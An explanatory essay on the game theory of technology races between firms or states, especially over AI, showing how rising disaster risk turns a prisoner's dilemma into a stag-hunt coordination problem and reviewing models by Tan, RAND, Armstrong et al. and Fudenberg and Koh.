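# Coordination or competition in technology races: when a firm stops only if its rival stops

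## How the risk of disaster changes a firm's best response

In a technology race, firms compete to advance the same technology ahead of one another. Advancing some technologies could set off a disaster, an event that permanently ends all firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Most recent writers have artificial intelligence in mind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives "loss of control" as the starkest case, in which an AI system past some unknown threshold might improve itself rapidly, and the result might be extinction.

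A firm in a technology race can keep racing by developing at full speed, or it can stop developing and go on selling what it has already built. The better choice depends partly on the size of the risk and may also depend on what the rival does. Some people think racing is better for a firm however high the risk. Others think that at high risk each firm would gladly stop, but only if its rival stopped too, so the firms would need to coordinate. Still others think firms can keep to a safe pace without being forced to.

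People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the race to build better AI is a prisoner's dilemma. In October 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI held an event where much of the talk was about "recursive self-improvement", AI systems designing better AI systems. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that one way of framing the problem there was as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody pressed the button, but each party does better by pressing it. Some attendees argued that this was the wrong game. Conitzer responded by writing down a two-player game to see which game it is and what that depends on. That seems the right way to settle the disagreement, and a table with four boxes can explain a surprising amount.

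### Two firms, two choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one example, two firms each choose once whether to stop or race, without seeing the other's choice.

If both stop, each earns 1, which serves as the unit for everything else. If at least one firm races, disaster comes with probability d, and then everyone gets 0. If disaster doesn't come, the payoffs depend on who raced. A firm that raced alone gets a = 1.5. Two firms that both raced get b = 1.2 each. A firm that stopped while its rival raced gets c = 0.6. Since the payoff in a disaster is zero, a firm's expected payoff is just the payoff without disaster multiplied by the chance, 1 − d, that disaster stays away:

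| The firm's expected payoff | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 1 | (1 − d) × 0.6 |
| Firm races | (1 − d) × 1.5 | (1 − d) × 1.2 |

The two firms are alike, so the rival's payoffs follow by swapping the roles.

The numbers are illustrative, and different ones would move every threshold derived from them. A firm that races alone earns more than it would if both firms stopped, because its better product takes customers from its rival. The rival therefore earns less than 1, which is what each firm earns if both stop. If both race, neither gets ahead of the other, but each has a better product to sell and so earns 1.2 rather than 1. This last assumption is the most debatable. If the firms are only competing for a fixed pool of customers, two racers might earn no more than two firms that stopped, or even less, given what racing costs.

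Another assumption is that d is the same whether one firm races or two. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption in a much richer model, in which firms advance through time and the danger depends only on the frontier, the technology level of the more advanced firm. In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms stop. Tables in which a second racer adds risk work differently in one important respect.

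### Three bands of risk

A firm's best response is the choice that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what its rival does. In the table, this is the choice with the higher entry in the column for the rival's choice. A choice that is the best response in both columns is a dominant choice. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, when each firm's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither firm could gain by changing its own choice alone.

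If the rival stops, a firm gets 1 from stopping and 1.5(1 − d) from racing. Racing is therefore better when d is below 1 − 1/a, or one third.

If the rival races, stopping yields 0.6(1 − d) and racing yields 1.2(1 − d), so racing is better regardless of the size of d.

Both firms do better racing together than stopping together if 1.2(1 − d) exceeds 1, that is, if d is below 1 − 1/b, or one sixth.

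So there are two thresholds, at one sixth and one third, and the game changes its character at each of them.

When d is below one sixth, racing is dominant, and both firms would choose it even if they could sign a binding contract. At d = 0.1, for instance, each gets 1.08 from racing together and 1 from stopping together. The public may see a 10% chance of disaster differently, but the firms have no conflict to resolve. Game theorists call this order of payoffs "Deadlock". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this order in each round: 2.4 for a player who is unsafe alone, 2 each if both are unsafe, 1 each if both are safe, and 0.6 for a player who is safe alone. Over the whole race, before accounting for risk, two players who are always unsafe expect 68 each and two who are always safe expect 59 each. Players who have been unsafe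 then risk losing their winnings, which reduces the 68 in proportion to the risk and brings it below 59 once the risk passes 9/68, about 13%. That risk applies to each player separately, while a disaster hits both firms, but both kinds of risk lower the expected payoff from mutual racing.

Between one sixth and one third, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. This is the table at d = 0.2:

| Payoffs at d = 0.2 | Rival stops | Rival races |
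|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 1 | 0.48 |
| Firm races | 1.2 | 0.96 |

Racing is still dominant, since a firm that races gets 1.2 instead of 1 if its rival stops, and 0.96 instead of 0.48 if its rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 0.96 each, although they would get 1 each if both stopped. The loss is small here but grows with d.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better to confess whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept quiet. Because confessing is dominant, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Likewise, a firm at d = 0.2 doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival's assurances don't change its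 choice, because even if it believes the rival will stop, it races and collects 1.2.

Above one third, this is no longer so. At d = 0.4 the table looks like this:

| Payoffs at d = 0.4 | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 1 | 0.36 |
| Firm races | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The risk of disaster lowers every payoff except the one from both firms stopping. A firm that races while its rival stops now gets 0.9, less than the 1 it would get by stopping too. Racing alone exposes the firm itself to disaster, and a 40% risk outweighs the gain from extra customers. If the rival races, racing is still better than stopping, with a payoff of 0.72 rather than 0.36. Each firm's best response is therefore to do what its rival does, which makes the game a coordination problem.

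The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both firms race, while the coordination problem has two if we ignore randomised choices, one in which both stop and one in which both race. Both firms prefer the one in which they stop, but once they expect either outcome, neither gains by changing its choice alone. The coordination problem is also called a stag hunt, an assurance game or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses "trust dilemma" for a race between states towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and also contrasts its two equilibria with the prisoner's dilemma's one.

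Which side of one third the firms are on determines what it takes to get them to stop. In the coordination problem, a believable promise to stop is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a perfectly believable promise achieves nothing, because the firm that hears it will race anyway. Either somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty, or the firms have to meet repeatedly so that each can punish the other later.

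### The stag hunt

The distinction goes back at least to Rousseau, who imagined early humans hunting a deer in his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*. Each hunter understood that he had to stay at his post, but if a hare came within reach, he chased it and did not much mind that his companions lost their deer. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) turns this story into a model of rival states that can arm or disarm. Every hunter in it ranks the outcomes the same way, from best to worst: trapping the stag together, chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, everybody chasing rabbits, and staying at one's post while somebody else chases a rabbit. The payoffs at d = 0.4 have the same order, at 1, 0.9, 0.72 and 0.36. The political scientist Robert Jervis also compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and asked what would make cooperation more likely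 in each.

When the risk of disaster is high, a firm in a race resembles the hunter in Jervis's version of the stag hunt more than the one in Rousseau's. Rousseau's hunter leaves his post because he hardly thinks about tomorrow. Jervis's hunter can want the stag more than anything and still go after the rabbit, because he fears that one of the others will. Another hunter might not understand the situation, might fail to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or might himself be worried about a third.

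In the plainest stag hunt, a hare is worth the same however many people chase hares, but at d = 0.4 a firm gets 0.9 if it races alone and 0.72 if its rival races too. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms notes that a hare hunter might likewise do a little better when the others hunt stag, since he avoids competition for the hare. Skyrms argues that the tension between risk and mutual benefit remains as long as this effect is small, and he counts such games as stag hunts too.

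### Against a rival that races anyway

In the right-hand column of the general table, stopping yields (1 − d) × 0.6 and racing yields (1 − d) × 1.2. Because 1 − d multiplies both, racing yields exactly twice as much as stopping at every level of risk short of certainty, so it remains the best response even when both payoffs are very small. At d = 0.9, racing yields 0.12 and stopping yields 0.06. At d = 0.99, the payoffs are 0.012 and 0.006.

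If its rival continues, a firm can't reduce the risk by stopping, because the rival already exposes everybody to the full risk. Stopping would only lose the firm customers to its rival if everybody survives. This remains true even if a disaster would harm the firm far beyond its lost profits, making its payoff a large negative number instead of zero. The firm would face that loss with the same probability whether it stopped or continued, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its choice.

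This column gives the strongest support to the view that risk never deters racing, but it is only half of the table, and a planner who forgets the other half will always recommend racing. Jervis gives an example in a footnote. In 1903 the British army considered in a memorandum whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money but be no worse off than before. By this reasoning, Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither side would build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

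A firm might face a risk so high that it would stop even if its rival kept racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) hold the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary how bad the catastrophe would be. Above a "cooperation threshold" a state pauses if its rival pauses, and above a "unilateral break threshold" it pauses even if its rival races. For the two firms, the cooperation threshold is d = 1/3, and no risk short of certain disaster would make a firm stop while its rival races. That would change only if one firm's restraint did some good on its own, for instance because a second racer would add to the danger.

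### How sure a firm has to be

In the coordination problem, the firm's best response depends on what its rival does, and the firm has to choose before it knows what that will be. Let q be the probability the firm assigns to its rival stopping.

If the firm stops, it expects q × 1 + (1 − q)(1 − d)c. If it races, it expects q(1 − d)a + (1 − q)(1 − d)b. Subtract one from the other and collect the terms, and stopping comes out ahead when

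q × [1 − (1 − d)a] > (1 − q) × (1 − d)(b − c).

Each side of this has a plain meaning. The bracket on the left is what a firm loses by racing when its rival would have stopped. The product (1 − d)(b − c) on the right is what it loses by stopping when its rival races. Each possible mistake counts in proportion to how likely it is. Solving for the belief at which the two sides are equal gives the threshold

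q* = (1 − d)(b − c) / [1 − (1 − d)a + (1 − d)(b − c)].

A firm whose q is above q* does better to stop, and one whose q is below it does better to race.

| Risk of disaster d | Loss from racing when the rival stops | Loss from stopping when the rival races | Belief needed to stop, q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
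| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

When the risk of disaster, d, is 0.4, a firm must be about 78% sure that its rival will stop before it stops too. At d = 0.7, stopping is about as good a bet as racing even if the rival has only a one-in-four chance of stopping. As d rises, racing against a firm that has stopped becomes a greater mistake, because it makes a safe situation dangerous. Being left behind also becomes a smaller loss, because it is less likely that anyone will survive to benefit from the lead. Racing is always the better response to a rival that races, as the right-hand column of the payoff table shows, but its advantage shrinks, so the firm has less reason to race as a hedge.

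The threshold falls below one half at d = 1 − 1/(a + b − c), which is about 0.52. Above that value, a firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so gives even odds that it stops, does better to stop. Stopping together is then "risk-dominant", while racing together is risk-dominant at values of d below 0.52. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the idea in a 1988 book as a way to choose between two equilibria. For two players, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player loses more by leaving. At d = 0.4 that is "both race", because a player loses 0.36 by leaving it and 0.1 by leaving "both stop".

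Stopping together is plainly better for both firms, but stopping makes sense for one firm only if it is sure enough that the other will stop too. Many game theorists would still expect two sensible players to reach the outcome they both prefer, and Harsanyi and Selten gave that consideration priority over risk dominance. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) challenges this view with a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both of you would be richer if both accepted, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90% sure that the other person will. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk it over. A firm at d = 0.35 needs to be more than 90% sure that its rival will stop.

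The same two economists first made a deeper argument for risk dominance in 1990. Suppose that the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In a race, each firm might have its own, slightly inaccurate estimate of d. A firm whose estimate is clearly below one third races whatever its rival does. If a firm's estimate is just above one third, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so the firm can put the chance that its rival will stop at no more than about 50%. It would stop only if that chance were above 90%, so it races. A firm with a slightly higher estimate can work this out and faces similar odds, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates as long as q*, the chance a firm requires before it will stop, exceeds one half, which is true for d up to about 0.52.

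When the risk of disaster is between one third and 0.52, both firms stopping is an equilibrium, but small private doubts about the size of the risk are enough to destroy it. Above 0.52, the same argument can't rule out the equilibrium in which both race. It would have to start from a level of risk at which a firm stops whatever its rival does, and with these payoffs no risk short of certainty is high enough. High risk therefore makes stopping the safer choice, but both firms may still race because each expects the other to.

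These results depend more on the exact payoffs than the three bands do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a payoff table for a race between states and warns against placing much weight on anything beyond the order of the payoffs. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination problem, but q*, the belief a firm needs, also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. With d at 0.4, cutting the lone racer's payoff from 1.5 to 1.3 lowers q* from 0.78 to 0.62. Raising the payoff of the firm left behind from 0.6 to 0.9 instead lowers q* to 0.64, while cutting that payoff to zero raises q* to 0.88.

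Jervis listed the same factors for states. Cooperation becomes more likely when each side gains less by exploiting the other and loses less by being exploited. He thought the fear of being exploited contributed most to the problem. In a stag hunt, a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may well go for the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his friends. Jervis also listed anything that makes each side expect the other to cooperate, which raises q but doesn't change q*. Suspicion lowers q, and it spreads because a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him, and so to leave their posts before he does.

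## The view that racing pays however high the risk

A firm does best to race if its rival will race whatever it does. Some people think this is the only case worth planning for. They argue that if one side stops, the other will build the technology anyway, and the side that stopped will face the same disaster and lose the prize as well. Most of them have countries in mind, usually the United States and China, but the argument is the same for firms.

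Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and compares it to the advantage the coalition had in the Gulf War, when its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems are improving themselves quickly by then.

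This is why he finds the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. He argues that Cold War arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more gained little, whereas a country that secretly broke an AI treaty might overtake everyone.

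Aschenbrenner doesn't think the risk is small. He wants the United States to lead by about two years, partly so that it can use some of that lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He most fears a close race in which nobody dares to slow down. But if two evenly matched rivals both follow his advice to seek a lead, they end up in the close race he fears.

*Against racing to AGI* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both said by 2025 that a more democratic world depends on democracies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian states do. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at all cognitive work. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute,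 a think tank, replied that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

*Against racing to AGI* breaks the view down into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. None of these requires the risk of disaster to be low. Supporters also argue that racing does little harm to safety, because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and work with. The paper replies that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next arrives.

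### The loss that cancels out

Real options theory gives economists a standard reason to expect danger to slow a race. It treats an irreversible investment as an option the investor can use later, and the more uncertain the result, the more valuable it is to wait and learn. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reasoning fails when a disaster hits everyone at once. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and is the most developed case for the view that risk doesn't deter racing.

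In Tan's model two countries can each deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each country loses D. Time spent on safety research raises π, though by less and less. V moves at random over time, as asset prices do in finance, but the results don't depend on how it moves. The expected payoffs are:

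Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country would rather lead than follow if the leader's payoff is the higher. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". What remains is that leading beats following when V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

and D has no part in that. Whether deployment is worth anything in itself is a separate matter. The leader breaks even when V equals

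[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π],

which does rise with D. Between these two values of V lies what Tan calls the "suicide region". There a country expects to lose by deploying, but it expects to lose more by letting its rival deploy.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and let π be 0.8 and I be 10. The last two columns show what each country gets when V is 25.

| Loss in a disaster, D | Leading beats following above V = | Leader breaks even at V = | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
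|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 0 | −10 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | −10 | −20 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | −30 | −40 |

The leader is always 10 better off than the follower. A larger D makes both worse off by the same amount, so it doesn't make racing more attractive. The region in which deployment is ruinous but still better than following widens because its upper edge rises while its lower edge stays fixed. The added cases are ones in which deployment would have been worthwhile with a smaller D.

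The published algebra has two errors, but Tan's main result still holds after both are corrected. One proposition subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, which reverses a sign. Another gives a condition for the region to exist that doesn't follow from the inequality above it. Solving that inequality gives D > SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)], so when the winner takes everything, any loss above zero is enough for the region to exist.

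A country might also think itself more careful than its rival, putting its own chance of building a safe AGI at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. The loss from a disaster, D, then no longer cancels, because following is more dangerous than leading. If D is 100, the difference is worth 10, which covers the cost of deploying, so the country would rather lead even if AGI were worth almost nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most afraid of a disaster could have the strongest reason to race. He therefore doubts that a smaller accident would slow the race, since a country that learned from it to fear a larger D might speed up.

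The case for racing depends heavily on how much of the prize the follower can expect. Tan puts this share, S, near zero, arguing that the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* questions this, since domination might take a lead of many generations of AI rather than one, and a rival can close the gap by stealing the leader's model. In the example, a follower's share of 25% would double the prize value at which leading beats following, from 12.5 to 25, and a share of 50% would remove any reason to be first.

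Tan uses this in one of his remedies, a treaty that guarantees the follower part of the prize. With D at 100, a share of 40% would hold both countries back until V reached 62.5, when deployment becomes worthwhile for the two combined. His other remedy would make the leader alone liable if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. The leader would have to put up the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after an extinction. He thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

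### What the rival does if a country waits

The follower's payoff in this model is what a country gets if its rival deploys straight away, with the same chance of disaster. The model has no payoff for the case in which neither deploys. Tan says openly that he is describing a race already under way, and his result depends on treating the opponent's acceleration as the default, not as a choice that anyone could influence.

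His own comparison with a nuclear standoff shows this. If neither side strikes first, both survive, so waiting is worth about zero. The prize needed to justify a first strike is then [I + (1 − π)D] / π, which rises with D and is also the leader's break-even point when the winner takes everything. So when waiting means survival, the two edges of the suicide region coincide and the region disappears.

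The missing case is easy to add to the AGI race. Let both countries get zero if neither ever deploys, and if both rush, let each have an even chance of being first. With V at 25 and D at 100 the payoffs are:

| The country's expected payoff | Rival never deploys | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Country never deploys | 0 | −20 |
| Country deploys | −10 | −15 |

Whatever the particular numbers, the suicide region is a coordination problem, with the payoffs in the same order as in a stag hunt. Deploying there is worse than nothing, so a country does best to hold back if its rival does. But if the rival deploys, the country does best to deploy too, because deploying is better than following. The region widens as the disaster gets worse, and throughout it both countries would hold back if each could count on the other to do so. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at lower losses, when D is between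 25 and 50 in this example. Below 25, both countries gain from racing together.

Tan's assumption still has some support, because holding back works only if it lasts. If each country expects the other to deploy in a year, and each would rather lead than follow, both will keep moving their plans earlier until they deploy as soon as leading is better than following. Tan accepts that monitoring could stop this for a time. A country that was sure its rival was years away from a working AGI could weigh the risk of deploying without worrying about being overtaken. But he expects the problem to return near the end of the race, when a country that sees it is about to lose might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

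### RAND's two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the rival as also having a choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk. The baseline is closer to pacing than to stopping, because in the model exactly one of the countries is certain to build AGI whatever they choose.

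The country that builds it gets A and the other gets B, which is smaller. At equal paces each has an even chance of being first. A country at the baseline pace has a chance of only x against a rival that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost for the added danger; call it k. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter, the expected payoffs are:

| The country's expected payoff | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
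|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline | 6 | 4 − k |
| Country accelerates | 8 − k | 6 − k |

Against a rival that accelerates, k cancels, as D does in Tan's model, so accelerating is worth 2 more however large k is. Against a rival that stays at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains 2 but loses k. The 2 is the extra prize a country can expect from accelerating alone, which in general is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If k is below that amount, accelerating is dominant and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If k is above it, they have a coordination problem, and both staying at baseline is an equilibrium, so the report's title describes only half of its result.

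Tan says the RAND model applies before a race begins, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate, and his own applies once the race is under way. But starting a race doesn't by itself prevent anyone from slowing down. The start matters only if it makes slowing down less likely, and that depends on the particular rival.

Abraham and colleagues list several changes that would alter their result. A country that gained more by coming second, for instance by building on the first one's work, would have little reason to hurry. If two accelerating countries created more danger than one, k would no longer cancel in the right-hand column, and a country might hold back even if its rival accelerated. Both countries in the model also see the same risks and rewards. If one put k at 1 while the other put it at 3, the first would accelerate regardless, and the second would follow if it knew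 this.

They also consider the case where AGI takes time to arrive. Each round, it fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose k is 1, too low to prevent a prisoner's dilemma in the single-round game. A country then gains 1 by accelerating alone, but only when AGI arrives. If p is 0.9, an average of nine rounds pass first. Staying at baseline is stable if it earns each country at least 1/9 more per round than accelerating alone would, so acceleration must be a poor investment in the short run. A firm that sells each improvement as it goes may well earn more by accelerating, and then the interim returns add to the pressure to race.

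Each country could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. This threat can keep both at the baseline pace while AGI is probably far off and the interim returns from restraint are good. It is a weaker deterrent when few rounds are left for punishment. In all of these versions, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to do the same.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

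The formal study of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). The paper models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

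A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly improves its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. The added danger costs it something only if it wins, and with n teams that happens one time in n. Balancing the two gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. As teams join, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, and so each takes fewer precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, so that differences in skill can outweigh anything a team gains by cutting corners:

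| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When five teams know nothing, each expects a payoff of 0.08. Each would expect 0.20 if all five took full precautions, but any one team could then gain by taking slightly fewer.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. When enmity is high, making capabilities public is usually more dangerous than letting each team know only its own, though it can be safer when enmity and μ are both low.

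Adding teams can make a race less dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

No team in this model can stop, and one of them always builds the AI, but a worse disaster still makes the teams more careful. The scale runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a safe win, so the worse the disaster, the less bad losing to a rival is by comparison, and the lower e becomes. With five teams that know nothing and μ at 2, all of them take full precautions once e falls to 0.4. The loss from a disaster doesn't cancel out of a team's decision, because the danger depends on how careful the winner is, and a careful team makes everyone safer by winning.

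### When the rival might stop

So the shared loss cancels only if the rival goes ahead regardless and the firm's own restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. Roussel and colleagues relax both conditions. Their formulas can be applied to two equally capable states with moderate uncertainty about the technology and a prize that goes wholly to the winner. In that case, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival once the loss from a disaster reaches about 0.76 times the value of a safe win. It pauses even against a racing rival once the loss reaches about 2.2 times that value, because a state that pauses in their model still has about one chance in three of getting there first, and the result is safe if it does.

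RAND's model assumes that restraint does no good against a rival that accelerates, but it allows for a rival that would hold back too. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model does the same for firms. Tan's model has no rival that would hold back. Aschenbrenner expects China to come to terms only once it is clear that the United States will win.

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the assumption that a rival is certain to race, and argues that what one side does affects what the other will do. The paper also holds that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, which lowers the payoff from racing together from 2 to 1 in its payoff table. The other payoffs stay at 3 each for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Racing is therefore still the better choice whatever the rival does, so the paper's argument depends on its claim that each side can influence the other.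 The paper leaves open what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

How likely the rival's restraint has to be depends on what is at stake. In Tan's model with S at zero, let q be the chance that the rival holds back for good if the country does. By waiting, the country expects to lose (1 − q)(1 − π)D. By deploying at once it expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting is better when

q > (πV − I) / [(1 − π)D].

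The minimum q now depends on the size of both the loss and the prize. With V at 25, q has to be above 50% if D is 100, above 25% if D is 200, and above 5% if D is 1,000. Somebody who believes as firmly as Aschenbrenner does in a decisive advantage might put V at 100, and then the country would need q to be above 35% even with D at 1,000.

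## The view that high risk makes stopping a matter of coordination

Some people accept that a firm does best to race if its rival is certain to race, but they don't accept that the rival is certain to. If the danger is high enough, they argue, the rival would also rather stop, as long as the firm does.

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, worked out this view in detail in July 2026. In the payoff table each firm chooses once, but in their model either firm can stop at any moment during the race. The table has an equilibrium in which both firms race even when the risk is high. That equilibrium disappears in their model if each firm immediately sees when the other stops.

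### A race that either firm can leave

The two firms start at the same level and develop at the same speed, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent racing. A firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's.

The danger at any moment is the hazard rate λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of a disaster within one year is 39%. The rate stays the same or rises as the frontier advances, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. It is as if disaster lay at some unknown level of technology, which the leading firm might reach at any moment. A firm following behind adds no danger, because the leader has already passed those levels safely.

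Both firms know how the hazard rate depends on the frontier, and each knows that the other is rational. They discount future profits at rate r.

### The test for stopping

Suppose the rival has already stopped. The firm can stop now, or develop for a short time dt and then stop. Its current profit is π, which grows at the proportional rate g as the firm advances.

If it stops now, it earns π for ever, which is worth π/r today. If it goes on for dt, it earns π × dt in the meantime. It then survives with probability 1 − λdt, and from that point it has a stream of profits worth (1 + g dt)π/r, which it discounts by 1 − r dt because it starts slightly later. Adding these up and ignoring terms in dt² gives

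π/r × [1 + (g − λ)dt].

Scaling further is therefore worthwhile as long as g, the proportional gain from scaling, is greater than λ, the danger. The firm stops when λ reaches g.

The discount rate does not affect this test. An impatient firm cares less about both the future profits it might lose and the extra profits it is taking the risk for. A disaster would wipe out the whole stream of profits, and advancing makes the whole stream larger, so the firm only has to compare the two rates.

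For the same reason, when the firms stop depends on how fast profits grow, not on how large they are. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which better technology lowers a firm's production costs. In a larger market the firms stop earlier, because they already earn a good margin on each sale, so a further cut in costs raises their profit by a smaller proportion. With their numbers, two firms in a market of size 5 race for about 0.59 units of time if the hazard rate is constant. In a market of size 9 or more they wouldn't race at all.

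### From a dilemma to a coordination problem

In the simplest case, a firm's profit is e^(αt_i − βt_j), where t_i is its own level and t_j is its rival's. Profit grows at rate α (the gain from scaling) if only the firm races, and shrinks at rate β (the erosion) if only its rival races. If both race, it grows at α − β.

We assume for now that the hazard rate is constant and that each firm either stops at once or races for ever. Profits that grow at rate x under a hazard rate λ are worth 1/(r + λ − x) per unit of current profit. The table measures time in years and uses r = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the values in several of Fudenberg and Koh's figures. We calculated the payoffs from their formulas, but they work through only the case in which λ is above α.

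| The firm | Its rival | Formula | Payoff at λ = 0.45 | Payoff at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Stops | 1/(r + λ − α) | 20 | 1.67 |
| Stops | Stops | 1/r | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Races | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 3.3 | 1.18 |
| Stops | Races | 1/(r + λ + β) | 1.25 | 0.74 |

At λ = 0.45 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival stops, a firm gets 20 by racing and 10 by stopping, and if its rival races, it gets 3.3 by racing and 1.25 by stopping. Both therefore race, and each gets about a third of what it would have had if both had stopped.

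When λ = 1 and its rival has stopped, a firm's payoff is 10 if it also stops but only 1.67 if it races, because racing exposes it to a disaster that would otherwise never happen. If the rival races, the firm does slightly better by racing too. This is a coordination problem because each firm does best by matching its rival's choice.

Comparing the formulas shows that both firms prefer stopping together to racing together when λ is above α − β, which is 0.25 here. If its rival stops, a firm prefers to stop too when λ is above α, which is 0.5. Racing is always the better response to a rival that races, because the last two formulas differ only by α. So this model has the same three bands of risk as the one-shot table, with the dilemma between 0.25 and 0.5.

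The width of the dilemma band is exactly β, so the more each firm takes from its rival by advancing, the higher the risk can rise before the dilemma ends. If a firm's progress did its rival no harm, there would be no dilemma at any level of risk, because each firm's private gain from advancing would also be the two firms' joint gain.

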